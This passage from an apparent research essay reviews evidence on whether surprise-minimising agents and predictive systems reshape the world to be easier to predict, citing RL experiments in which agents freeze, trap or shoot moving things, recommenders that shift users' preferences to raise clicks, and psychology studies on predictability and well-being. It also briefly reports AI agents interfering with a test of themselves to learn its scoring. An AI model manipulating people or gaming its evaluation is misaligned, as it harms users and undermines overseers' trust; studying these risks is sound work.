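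It isn't always easy to predict whether a game will produce skill or passivity. In Atari's Freeway, the player tries to cross a busy road. Hugessen and colleagues found that a surprise-minimising agent scored zero. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, found that SMiRL did better in Freeway than the other methods they tested, and attributed this to it avoiding the cars. The two teams used different training algorithms, so small technical choices may determine whether the agent learns to cross safely or never crosses.

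Researchers have tried to fix this by adding pressure to explore. Fickinger and colleagues gave one body two controllers that take turns. One, called Control, gets a reward for familiar observations, while the other, called Explore, gets a reward when Control is surprised. In a set of rooms, some dark and some full of flashing lights, Control first learned to go to a dark room. Explore learned to go back to the lights, and Control then learned to lock a door to make it harder for Explore to return. SMiRL agents in the same rooms turned to face the wall or stayed in the dark.

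Hugessen and colleagues instead let the agent choose, at the start of each round, whether to seek surprise or avoid it. The agent learns to prefer whichever choice moves the entropy further from what random behaviour would produce. It came to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris. This makes the agent more versatile, but the designers no longer decide whether it tries to create order or disorder.

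Furutanpey and Dustdar reward their agent throughout for roughly the information it gains, minus a penalty for randomness that learning can't reduce. The agent reached the exit of a maze in 79% of attempts in its best stretch, but in only 4% by the end of training, since it had nothing left to learn about the maze. They expected this drop because their theory implies that the agent explores until it understands a place and then prefers less random outcomes.

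Curiosity of this kind delays the preference for low entropy but does not remove it. Such an agent would at first be interested in people because it could gain information about them. Once it had learned all it could about someone's habits, whatever remained unpredictable would bring no more reward and would still incur the penalty.

### What the model expects

A SMiRL agent normally gets its expectations from what it has just seen, but designers can choose them instead. Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris agent's model with a picture of a box pattern or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged the blocks to match, using the same reward formula as before. This result illustrates Friston's answer to the dark-room problem, but it also supports the critics, because the researchers' picture determined what the agent built.

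Berseth and colleagues note that what surprises an agent also depends on which types of observation its model includes. If the model tracks only what is in view, the agent can get rid of a disturbance by turning away. If it also tracks things out of sight, turning away leaves the agent uncertain about where those things are, which gives it a reason to go and deal with them.

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a goat that wanders near the agent. An agent whose only objective is to make its next observation predictable will avoid the goat. An agent whose objective is to be certain about the state of the world will find the goat and keep track of it. If its objective is also to keep the world the same, it will build a fence around the goat.

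### Freezing, trapping and shooting

Rhinehart and colleagues tested these differences in three simple worlds. In one, coloured particles moved around a room beside an empty room, and the agent could stop a particle permanently by tagging it. An ordinary surprise-minimising agent, which modelled only what it could see, often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them. The researchers' agent kept beliefs about things it couldn't see and tried to stop those beliefs from changing, so it searched for the particles and froze them.

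In a second world, the new agent tended to approach a bouncing box and freeze it. A variant whose objective also included gaining information pinned the box against a wall, where it could still move a little. In a third world, set in Doom, the agent turned on the spot and shot approaching monsters. None of these agents received a reward for capturing or killing. The results come from only three training runs per method, but the behaviour appeared in all three worlds.

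Hugessen and colleagues found something similar in a field of butterflies that move at random. The surprise-minimising agent caught the butterflies, because an empty field looks the same from one moment to the next, while the surprise-seeking agent left them alone. In a small field this made little difference, because an agent moving at random also caught most of them. Furutanpey and Dustdar likewise found that SMiRL agents in a small field caught 2.7 butterflies per round, compared with 2.3 for random movement. In a larger field random movement caught few, so catching them deliberately lowered entropy much more.

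Curiosity did not stop Furutanpey and Dustdar's agent from catching butterflies either. The agent caught 3.5 per round, mainly because a field with fewer butterflies was a new situation for it.

These are the closest existing tests of step 4, and they partly support it. Whether an agent hid from moving things or removed them depended on what it could do and whether it kept track of things out of view. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that in real life, without safeguards, their agent "may learn to trap or destroy" living things around it, unless it judges that cooperation would reduce its uncertainty more. They also expect that several such robots in one place would learn to trap or disable each other.

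However, SMiRL and similar methods reward sameness, which is stricter than predictability. Suppose a train goes round a loop of eight stations and is never late. Over a day, its position has 3 bits of entropy, because it spends equal time at each station. A predictor that knows the timetable is never surprised, so it gains nothing by stopping the train. A SMiRL agent that tracks only how often the train has been at each station expects 3 bits of surprise at each step, and could remove them by keeping the train at one station. SMiRL's behavior may therefore overstate how far a predictor would go to stop things moving.

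One of Rhinehart and colleagues' agents comes closer to a predictor, because its reward depended only on how certain it was about the present state of the world, so changes it could foresee did not lower its reward. In the Doom world it still shot monsters, though fewer than the agents rewarded for keeping everything the same.

### An experiment with other agents

Particles and butterflies have no interests, and the Doom monsters attack the player, so shooting them is the point of the game. Testing the claim about people directly would require other agents with their own goals, which the surprise-minimising agent could harm and which could resist or cooperate with it. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, although the software for it exists.

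The researchers could build a small town with four residents, each trained to gather food and keep its own score. The surprise-minimising agent would never see those scores. It could leave the residents alone, lock each in a small room, feed them so that they settle into a routine, or remove them. Suppose a free resident is equally likely to be on any of 16 squares at each step, which gives it 4 bits of entropy. Locking it up leaves 1 bit, a routine leaves a quarter of a bit, and removal leaves none. Locking and feeding each take 10 steps to arrange, and removal takes 50. The residents move as before until the change is complete.

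| What the agent does | Total surprise over 100 steps, in bits | Total surprise over 1,000 steps, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the residents alone | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Locks them up | 520 | 4,120 |
| Feeds them | 250 | 1,150 |
| Removes them | 800 | 800 |

With these invented numbers, an agent that plans 100 steps ahead does best by feeding the residents, and one that plans 1,000 steps ahead does best by removing them. If feeding is impossible, the 100-step agent locks them up. The researchers could vary the planning horizon, the available actions and the penalty for each action, and check whether trained agents change their behaviour at the calculated points.

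They could also fix the agent's model so that it always predicts the residents will be present, with each missing resident adding 4 bits of surprise at every step. Removing the residents would then cause the agent about as much surprise as leaving them all free. But the agent could still lock them up, because the model would predict only that they are present, not that they are free.

Two comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. The researchers could replace the residents with particles that move in the same way, to test whether resistance and cooperation make any difference. They could also reward some agents for correct predictions and others for sameness, to measure how much of the freezing and trapping comes from SMiRL's stricter goal. In addition, they should let some agents cover their own cameras, since an agent with that option might ignore the residents.

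The main measurement would be the residents' own scores. If those scores fell as the residents became harder to predict, even with agents rewarded only for correct predictions, that would be the first direct evidence for the claim about people. If the agents mostly covered their cameras or fed the residents, even over long horizons and when removing the residents was easy, the claim would look much weaker.

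## Evidence on whether predictive systems change what they predict

Forecasts, search rankings and news feeds already reach very large numbers of people, so some of the evidence can come from systems in use. It bears on three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Predictions affect outcomes.
2. Their effect makes the outcomes easier to predict.
3. The system has this effect because its training, or the people who chose it, favoured systems that had it.

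A bakery shows how some of these three claims can be true without the others. Suppose between 150 and 250 customers want a loaf each day, and the baker makes as many loaves as the sales software forecasts. If the software forecasts 100, the shop sells exactly 100 and the forecast is perfect, but at least 50 people go home without bread. The software has affected sales and made them more predictable, but it may have forecast 100 by accident. If the owner of a chain of bakeries tries several programs and keeps the most accurate, she will favour one that forecasts too low, and then all three claims are true.

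The worry about powerful predictors depends mostly on selection for accuracy, which would keep pushing outcomes towards predictability, and more strongly as systems gained influence. Apart from slow drift of the kind Kosoy described, effects that were not selected for could make outcomes either more or less predictable.

### Predictions that changed outcomes

In the summer of 2014, a widely noticed forecast put the Ebola epidemic in West Africa at up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015. It assumed no further intervention and turned out to be far too high. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a collection by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, quotes a later assessment that the forecast served as a "call to arms" for the international response, which helped to avoid the worst case. The forecast therefore probably helped prevent the outcome it described, though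 how much it contributed is uncertain because nobody can observe how the epidemic would have gone without it. A predictor scored on how closely its forecast matched the final number of cases would have had a reason not to publish it.

The same collection suggests that confident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 may have contributed to her defeat. James Comey, then director of the FBI, later acknowledged that he had assumed she would win, and that this was a factor in his decision to tell Congress shortly before the vote that he had reopened an investigation into her emails. It is less clear how much published forecasts shaped his assumption.

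Experiments give firmer evidence. A search ranking is a kind of forecast, because the engine puts first what it predicts people will want. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much the ranking itself changes what people click. Its 85 participants used a browser extension that randomly rearranged some search results before the page appeared. Over five months, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. When it moved the top result down one place, that result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points.

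The participants were not a random sample, because the researchers recruited them personally. However, the European Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain during its case against Google, which it fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. That case was about steering people for profit, which a platform can do without aiming to make them more predictable.

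*Performative Power* (2022) gives a smaller figure for search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its click rate by about 21%, though only from 2.3% to 2.8% of appearances. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by altering its algorithm. Experiments can only show that it is at least a certain size, because nobody can try every alteration.

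Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that researchers found the algorithm behind the "For You" feed on X, the social network, treats outrage as a sign of interest and fills the feed accordingly. This is evidence of a systematic error about what people want, but further evidence would be needed to show that the feed changes them.

A recommendation algorithm might change what it predicts by influencing the people who write the posts. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reports that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. It argues that many of the problems people blame on either users or algorithms come from both together. Changed behaviour on a platform is therefore weak evidence about what the algorithm was designed or trained to do.

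### Outcomes that became easier to predict

Perhaps the best-known candidate is the Black–Scholes formula, published in 1973, which gives a theoretical price for an option. An option is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price by a certain date. A commenter on Sempere's collection wrote that option prices could be almost anything before the formula appeared, and converged on it fairly quickly afterwards. Another told a story, possibly apocryphal, in which prices were already close to the theory and then came to match it precisely. Traders could use the formula to profit from prices that departed from it, and their trades pushed those prices back.

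The two accounts differ on how much changed, but in both a published model made prices more predictable. Traders could now work out an option's price from the share's price, though they still had to guess how the share's price would move. Nobody had chosen the formula for its effect on prices. But traders may have kept using it because it matched actual prices, which it did partly because they were using it. That would be a weak form of selection for that effect.

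In the search experiment, whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so several different rankings were nearly self-fulfilling. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there. Relevance still mattered, and the ranking whose top result was the most predictable choice was apparently also the most useful.

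Whether a forecast makes events more predictable depends on how people respond to each other. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models two types of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible. Suppose any of ten restaurants could become the fashionable one, with equal probability. A trusted critic can make one fashionable by naming it, which removes 3.3 bits of uncertainty that no amount of study would have removed. When there are enough hermits, the group tends towards one stable outcome, which the forecaster has to work out and cannot choose.

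Recommendation systems could make people more predictable by making their choices more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studies this using simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. It measures how alike two users' choices are by dividing the number of items both chose by the number at least one chose. If two people each watch ten films, five of them the same, their overlap is 5/15, or one third. The paper compares each system with an ideal one that knows everyone's tastes.

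Training a recommendation system only once raised the overlap between users' choices slightly above the ideal level, but the overlap then returned to that level. When the system was retrained at every step on choices it had already influenced, the overlap kept growing without a matching gain in how useful the items were to users. This happened with every method except random recommendation. The users whose choices became most like other people's generally benefited least from the system.

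More overlap between users' choices should make those choices easier to predict, as in the example of 100 people who all copy one person, but Chaney and colleagues did not measure entropy. Their simulation did not reward systems for making users' choices more alike, so the result supports the claim about predictability but not the claim about selection. The users' tastes also stayed fixed, so the simulation does not show whether a recommender would gain by changing them.

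### Selection and hidden incentives

The fullest test of selection is *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), in which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when a learning system will raise its score by changing the data it encounters. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift, and they call the incentive to cause it hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist. They tested whether changing the training method, while keeping the scoring the same, could make the learner act on a hidden incentive.

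In one of their tests, a pure predictor predicts two random numbers at each step. Both numbers average zero and the penalty is the squared error, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected penalty at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step. An inaccurate prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds a little over 0.25 to the expected penalty now, but makes the other number completely predictable at the next step.

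Their other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays each round against its own previous choice.

| Choice in the previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation is the warning sign in this game because it means the learner is giving up current reward to improve its later circumstances.

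With ordinary training, learners almost never acted on the hidden incentive in either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it compares the learners, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as learning speed. In large populations, learners often made the false prediction or cooperated. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made this more likely.

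This happens partly because the comparison includes consequences that each learner ignores. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 in every later round, while cooperators keep earning 0. By the time the method compares them, it usually ranks the defector lower and replaces it with a copy of a cooperator. The same behaviour appeared with a different outer method that judged learners on their total reward over several rounds, but disappeared when that judgement was based on only one round.

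Population-based training could lead learners to act on the incentive even when it compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suspect that correlation was responsible. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so cooperation tends to go with the better rewards in the lower row of the table. In support of this, they found that a simple learner that had no population and gave no weight to future rewards came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions. A system can therefore act as if it were investing in its future even when future rewards play no part in its objective.

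Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, another learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours that behaviour. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level under ordinary training. The main exceptions were small populations whose learners were compared very often, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

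The researchers also built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender predicted which article a reader would click and put one article at the top. They programmed the site so that seeing that article always raised the reader type's interest in its topic, and so that readers came back more often if they liked what they saw. Some change in the readership was therefore certain, and the researchers tested whether selecting for accuracy would increase it.

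With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and both the mix of readers and their interests changed faster. Among systems with the same accuracy, those trained this way caused more change, but only above about 60% accuracy. Below that they caused less, perhaps because weaker systems could not exploit their influence. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained.

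Context swapping did not work on the news site. Under population-based training, it did not noticeably reduce the change in readers, and without that training it mainly hampered learning. The copies of the site diverged as their readers changed, so a recommender suited to one copy could be wrong for the next.

These experiments are good evidence that selection for accuracy, one of Hudson's four routes, can produce a system that makes its own task easier. The loss of nine types of reader resembles the emptier world of step 4, although the readers only leave a website. But the researchers gave every learner a simple way to benefit from its influence, and results from a toy site don't show how often real platforms offer one.

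### Russell's claim about recommender systems

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that the algorithms on real platforms have already made users more predictable. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because a platform can then show people items that they are likely to click. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and gave the resurgence of fascism as one consequence of these algorithms.

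A 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated recommender would change what its users want, but asked for evidence that this was happening. Its author expected any gain from changing people to be too small to distinguish from noise, or small compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. The post also noted that introducing someone to a new video channel can make their next clicks easier to predict without changing what they want. One reply cited Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Those experiments show that a company used a method that could learn to change what people want, but not that the method did so.

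Rewarding clicks is also different from rewarding accuracy. Someone who clicks on 10% of items is easier to predict (0.47 bits of uncertainty per item) than someone who clicks on 60% (0.97 bits), but the platform gets six times as many clicks from the second person. A reward for clicks favours only those predictable people who nearly always click, much like a scoring rule with a bonus for one outcome.

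*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated recommender that learned to change users' behaviour in order to get more clicks. The system made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%. The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out a user's politics and the next quarter showing mostly articles that the user disliked. It then returned to articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click. It did this to every type of user except centrists.

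A rough calculation shows why this strategy increases clicks. Showing only left-wing articles to that user would bring about 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the limit, the system would get about 0.8 clicks from those and 16.5 from the other 22 recommendations, or 17.3 in total. The user's clicks on left-wing articles would become only a little more predictable, with entropy falling from 0.97 to 0.81 bits. A moderate whose chance of clicking rose from 30% to 60% would become harder to predict. The simulation therefore supports Russell's claim about manipulation more than his claim about predictability. That support also depends on real people reacting as the simulated users did, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the environment, drawing on studies of social media.

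*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which a system trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences "to one spot". This narrowing of tastes is closer to what Russell described. A system that considered only the user's next choice had the same effect to a lesser degree, so removing the incentive to plan ahead did not remove the effect.

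The researchers also measured how far each system moved people's tastes from their natural course, which they approximated with random recommendations. On this measure, the long-term system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system penalised for shifting preferences. The penalty is conservative and could also discourage changes that users would welcome.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". The 2024 search experiment measured a platform's influence, and the 2026 study of X found a systematic error in its feed, but neither finding concerns whether users became more predictable. Russell's claim is a plausible account of an incentive, but there is still no direct evidence that platforms have changed people in the way he describes.

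### Markets that reward upheaval

Prediction markets can give traders the opposite incentive, since causing an unlikely event pays far more than ensuring a likely one. Traders have more often tried to influence the price than the event. In July 2017 an unknown polling firm, Delphi Analytica, published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, contracts on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then ended the day at 70. Anyone who bought at the low and sold at the close made 11%. Someone in a chat room set up by PredictIt users apparently faked the poll. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought the motive was probably more to fool the press than to make a profit. Kid Rock later said he would take a "hard look" at running, so the fake poll may have made the race less predictable.

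Causing an unlikely event isn't always harmful. Sempere's collection includes a hedge fund that buys into troubled companies, replaces their managers and profits if they recover. It also includes an attack on the scoring system of Replication Markets, a project that pays people to forecast whether scientific findings will hold up. The project found that a coordinated group had submitted about a third of its surveys in one round. Sempere suspects the group had agreed on unlikely answers to win prizes that the organisers awarded before anyone knew the results.

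In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that AI agents had also interfered with a test of themselves, apparently to learn how it was scored. However, these agents were pursuing tasks rather than making predictions.

### Tests that would settle the question

The most direct test would give a deployed forecaster a choice between equally accurate forecasts with different effects. An analysis of election polls quoted in Sempere's collection shows that such choices exist, because either of two different forecasts can come true if published, even though one causes the candidate who would otherwise have won to lose.

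Suppose volunteers ask an app each evening whether they will exercise before or after work the next day, and they do what it predicts 80% of the time, whichever answer it gives. Both answers are equally accurate, but if exercising before work makes the rest of the day more regular, predicting it also makes later questions easier to answer. An app that had learned to make people predictable would therefore favour that answer, while one that only matched its forecasts to events would have no reason to.

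The app might also say "before work" because that answer was common in its training data. Researchers could rule this out by starting with simulated volunteers and deciding at random which answer leads to the regular day. An app that didn't favor regular days would then choose the answer leading to one half the time. About 800 choices would usually be enough to detect an app that chose it 55% of the time.

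The researchers could make a further comparison, based on Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering, by training a second forecaster in the same way but in a world where its answers have no effect on people. If the two forecasters then made different choices, the difference would come from the influence that only the first had during training. Repeating this with forecasters trained on past data, selected by their live records, or trained by reinforcement learning would show which methods lead a forecaster to favor predictable people.

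A platform company could test whether its forecasts change outcomes by publishing them in a random half of towns and keeping them secret in the rest. A difference in outcomes between the two groups would show that the forecasts had an effect, and a difference in entropy would show whether they had made life more predictable. Randomizing by town is better than randomizing by individual because people influence their neighbours. Randomizing by individual would require assuming that people don't affect one another, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) does when it uses the effect of a search result's position to set a lower bound on a platform's power.

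The company's records could then show whether it had been selecting models for influence. If the models it kept were more accurate than the dropped ones on published forecasts but not on sealed ones, their advantage came from changing events.

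## How much people gain and lose from predictability

People often pay to make their lives more predictable. They buy insurance, sign long leases and turn down higher wages for a secure job. A system that made the world easier to forecast might therefore benefit them, which would weaken step 5 of the argument, the claim that people are worse off in the most predictable worlds. Psychologists have found that people suffer when life is either too unpredictable or too monotonous.

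### Plans, promises and laws

Someone who plants an orchard waits years for a full crop, which makes sense only if nobody is likely to seize the land in the meantime. People who lend money have to predict that the borrower will repay it, and people who drive through a green light have to predict that drivers on the other road will stop. If one driver in a thousand ignored red lights, someone who crossed ten junctions a day and met one car at each would be in danger about four times a year.

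The rule of law is perhaps the strongest example. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), defined it as government by rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how officials will use their powers and plan accordingly. A shopkeeper who knows what the law forbids can avoid doing it, but under an arbitrary government even an obedient shopkeeper has reason to be afraid.

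Hayek wanted the government to be predictable to its citizens, not the other way round. Citizens who know the rules can do whatever they like within them, which may make them harder for the government to forecast. Similarly, traffic lights make it almost certain that cars will stop on red, but leave drivers to decide where they are going. A predictor that had to forecast every journey would be more accurate if drivers' destinations were also chosen for them.

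### Shocks that may or may not come

Uncertainty can also be unpleasant in itself. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) showed 45 volunteers pictures of rocks and asked them to guess whether there was a snake underneath. Whenever there was a snake, the volunteer got a painful electric shock to the hand, whatever they had guessed. Over 320 rounds, the chance of a snake under a given rock ranged from 10% to 90% and changed every 26 to 38 rounds. The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was, and asked 65 times how stressed they felt.

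Stress was highest when people thought a shock had a 50% chance. It rose and fell with the variance of the outcome, which also worsens an honest forecaster's Brier score, so uncertainty added as little stress when a shock was very likely as when it was very unlikely. In this experiment, making shocks easier to forecast would therefore also have calmed the volunteers, provided they knew about the change. Their own estimates of the odds predicted their stress better than the true odds did, so a machine that could predict the shocks would not have calmed them unless they were told its predictions.

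The effect was modest. The regression coefficient for uncertainty was 0.10, compared with 0.07 for the number of recent shocks and 0.25 for the person's previous stress rating. Pupil size and skin conductance, two physical signs of stress, also rose with uncertainty. Because the researchers changed the odds themselves, the study is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey would be. But the volunteers were healthy and aged 19 to 35, and the only outcomes were bad (a shock) or neutral (no shock). Volunteers whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely also guessed better (a correlation of 0.37), so such stress may help people learn about danger.

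Foreseeing pleasant events seems to help too. In 1976 the psychologist Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Residents who knew when the visits would happen did better than those who got visits at random times, and about as well as residents who chose the times themselves.

### Unpredictable childhoods

Children may have the most to lose from unpredictability because they depend on adults for nearly everything. In *Unpredictability is a childhood adversity that contributes to mental health problems*, Glynn, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported on 29,861 children, after adding five questions about unpredictable parents and households to routine check-ups at 19 clinics in Orange County, California. Among children old enough to answer for themselves, those who reported at least four kinds of unpredictability had 1.6 to 6.1 times the odds of various diagnoses,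 including depression, anxiety and sleep disorders, compared with those who reported none.

Fifty children reported at least four kinds of unpredictability but none of the adversities that clinics usually ask about, such as abuse. Their odds of depression were 11.7 times those of children who reported neither. If 2% of the comparison group had depression, about 19% of the 50 would have had it. A few more or fewer diagnoses among the 50 would change the 11.7 estimate a lot.

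These are correlations, and Glynn and colleagues collected the answers and diagnoses over the same period, so they could not tell whether the unpredictability or the illness came first. A child's illness can disrupt a household, and a depressed teenager may remember home as more chaotic than it was. The results changed little when the researchers adjusted for type of health insurance, a rough guide to family income.

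Other studies have found weaker links. *Anhedonia underlies the association between childhood unpredictability and adult PTSD symptoms* reports correlations above 0.19 between an unpredictable childhood and later symptoms of post-traumatic stress in each of three groups, which total 621 people. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. For disordered eating, *A Systematic Review and Meta‐Analytic Assessment of Unpredictability and Disordered Eating* gives an average correlation of 0.11 among 10,210 people. Unpredictability is probably bad for children, but most of the differences between them have other causes.

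### Boredom and curiosity

Monotony can be hard to bear as well. In 1954 William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott, psychologists at McGill University, paid male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed and do nothing. The students wore goggles that let in light but no shapes, along with gloves and cardboard cuffs that limited touch. They could leave whenever they liked, and despite the good pay, few stayed more than two or three days. Many found it hard to think clearly, and some had hallucinations.

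This is about as close as anyone has come to putting people in Friston's dark room. But the students lacked company and exercise as well as surprises, so their distress may have had several causes. The length of stay must also matter, since people now pay for an hour in a flotation tank.

In a much shorter but better-known experiment, published in 2014, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and several colleagues left 55 students alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do but entertain themselves with their thoughts. Each student could press a button to get an electric shock they had already felt once. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, report that 25 of them pressed it at least once, even though three-quarters of the group had said they would pay to avoid another shock. Wilson's team concluded that many people find it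 unpleasant to be alone with their thoughts.

Fox and colleagues (2014) replied in *Is thinking really aversive?* that more than half the students never pressed the button, and that only 17% pressed it more than twice. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) answered in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had expected people to enjoy thinking, and that the data had surprised them.

Eder and colleagues tested the explanation in four experiments with 254 people. In one, 70 people could press buttons for a mild shock, a shock they already knew, a strong shock or a shock of random strength. Of these, 62 shocked themselves, and most tried all four buttons, although the mild shock should have been enough if they only wanted a distraction from their thoughts. In another experiment, helping people to think pleasant thoughts did not stop them from shocking themselves. Eder and colleagues concluded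 that many people were curious about the shocks. They also cite a study in which people passing the time with prank pens clicked most often on those that might or might not give a shock.

The possibility of a shock made de Berker's volunteers tense, but it attracted people who had nothing to do and were given a pen that might shock them. One likely reason is that the people with pens could decide whether and when to find out if they would be shocked. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how much the shocks hurt, so this comparison is only suggestive. In Schulz's retirement home, residents who chose the times of visits had no clear advantage over those who were only told the times, which is another reason for caution.

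### Variety in everyday life

In *Association between real-world experiential diversity and positive affect*, Heller, Shi and colleagues (2020) applied Shannon's formula to people's movements outside the laboratory. They tracked the phones of 122 young adults in New York and Miami for three to four months and asked about their mood every other day. For each day, they calculated the entropy of how a person split their time between places, then divided it by the logarithm of the number of places in the area. A day split equally between four places scores twice as high as one split equally between two.

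People felt happier, more excited or more relaxed on days with higher entropy, though no less nervous or upset. The link held after allowing for the weather, the day of the week and the distance travelled. Novelty seemed to matter more than entropy, because entropy no longer predicted a better mood once the researchers allowed for how many places a person was visiting for the first time in the study. Visiting more new places one day predicted a better mood the next, but a good mood also predicted visiting more new places the next day. This is again a correlation, and the researchers say only an experiment could show what causes what.

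The measure also captures variety rather than unpredictability. A bus driver with a fixed timetable would score high but still be easy to predict, like the train on its loop.

Later studies only partly agree with Heller and colleagues. *GPS-Derived Daily Mobility and Daily Well-Being in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tracked 109 Swiss people aged 65 to 89. On days when they visited more places, they were more satisfied with life, but their mood was no better. *GPS-Based Approaches to Assessing Psychosocial Health in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Hyun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 such studies, all observational, and found mixed results. In Hong Kong, *Mobility Patterns and Mental Health During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Leung, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that people whose journeys became less varied went on to have more symptoms of depression,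 and that people with more symptoms went on to make less varied journeys. Only 145 of the 2,508 people invited supplied usable data.

Some people say they want variety even when it isn't pleasant. Oishi and Westgate (2021), in *A psychologically rich life*, define such a life as one with a variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective, and argue that it is a kind of good life distinct from a happy or a meaningful one. About a third of the people they surveyed said that undoing their biggest regret would have made their lives richer in this sense. But when Oishi's team made people in nine countries choose only one of these three lives, 50% to 70% in each country chose the happy life and 14% to 39% the meaningful one, according to Scientific American. Roughly 7% to 17% chose the psychologically rich life.

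A rich life can also be painful. In samples of 158 and 435 people, Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, found that grief was one of the emotions that best distinguished rich lives, along with delight in one sample and thrill in the other. Todd Kashdan, a psychologist who has long studied curiosity, doubts that richness is good for everyone. In *Psychological Richness*, he compares an adventurer with a contented monk who has risen at the same hour for decades. The adventurer's love of variety doesn't show that the monk is missing anything. Kashdan also reports an unpublished reanalysis in which the richness questionnaire seemed to measure four or five different things.

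### Being predictable to someone else

None of these studies tests step 5 directly. Step 5 is about people whom an outside system can predict almost perfectly, while the studies are about how predictable or varied life is for the person living it, mostly within ordinary limits.

People can become easier for others to predict while becoming less sure of their own futures. *Job loss disrupts individuals' mobility and their exploratory patterns* (Centellegher, De Nadai and colleagues, 2025) analysed the movements of nearly a million phone users in seven US states in 2020. The researchers inferred that people had lost their jobs when they stopped going to work, after allowing for jobs that people could do from home. Even excluding workplaces, the entropy of how these people divided their time between places fell by almost 0.8 standard deviations. An outsider could have guessed where they were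 more accurately, but many of them were presumably less sure how they would pay next year's rent. The researchers did not measure well-being and could have misclassified some people, but this fall in entropy seems unlikely to reflect an improvement in their lives.

Being easy to forecast is not bad in itself, though. Suppose a woman catches the same bus on 95% of mornings because she likes her job, and a prisoner is in his cell at that time on 95% of mornings because the door is locked. The entropy is 0.29 bits in both cases, and a record of where they were would not show that she could have accepted a lift from a friend and he could not.

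Over longer periods, the prisoner is easier to predict than the woman. If she has a 1% chance each month of moving house or changing jobs, she has a 70% chance of doing so at least once in ten years. A system that tried hard to reduce its uncertainty about her would gain by preventing her from doing either, even if it never disturbed her mornings.

A predictable world also doesn't have to be monotonous for the people in it. Passengers on a cruise see a new port every day, even though the crew know the route months in advance. A system could in principle give people endless novelty and still predict all of it. But a cruise also leaves room for things the crew can't predict, such as which cafés passengers will choose ashore and who will miss the ship. A system rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to accept that uncertainty for the sake of people's enjoyment.

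### A future without boredom

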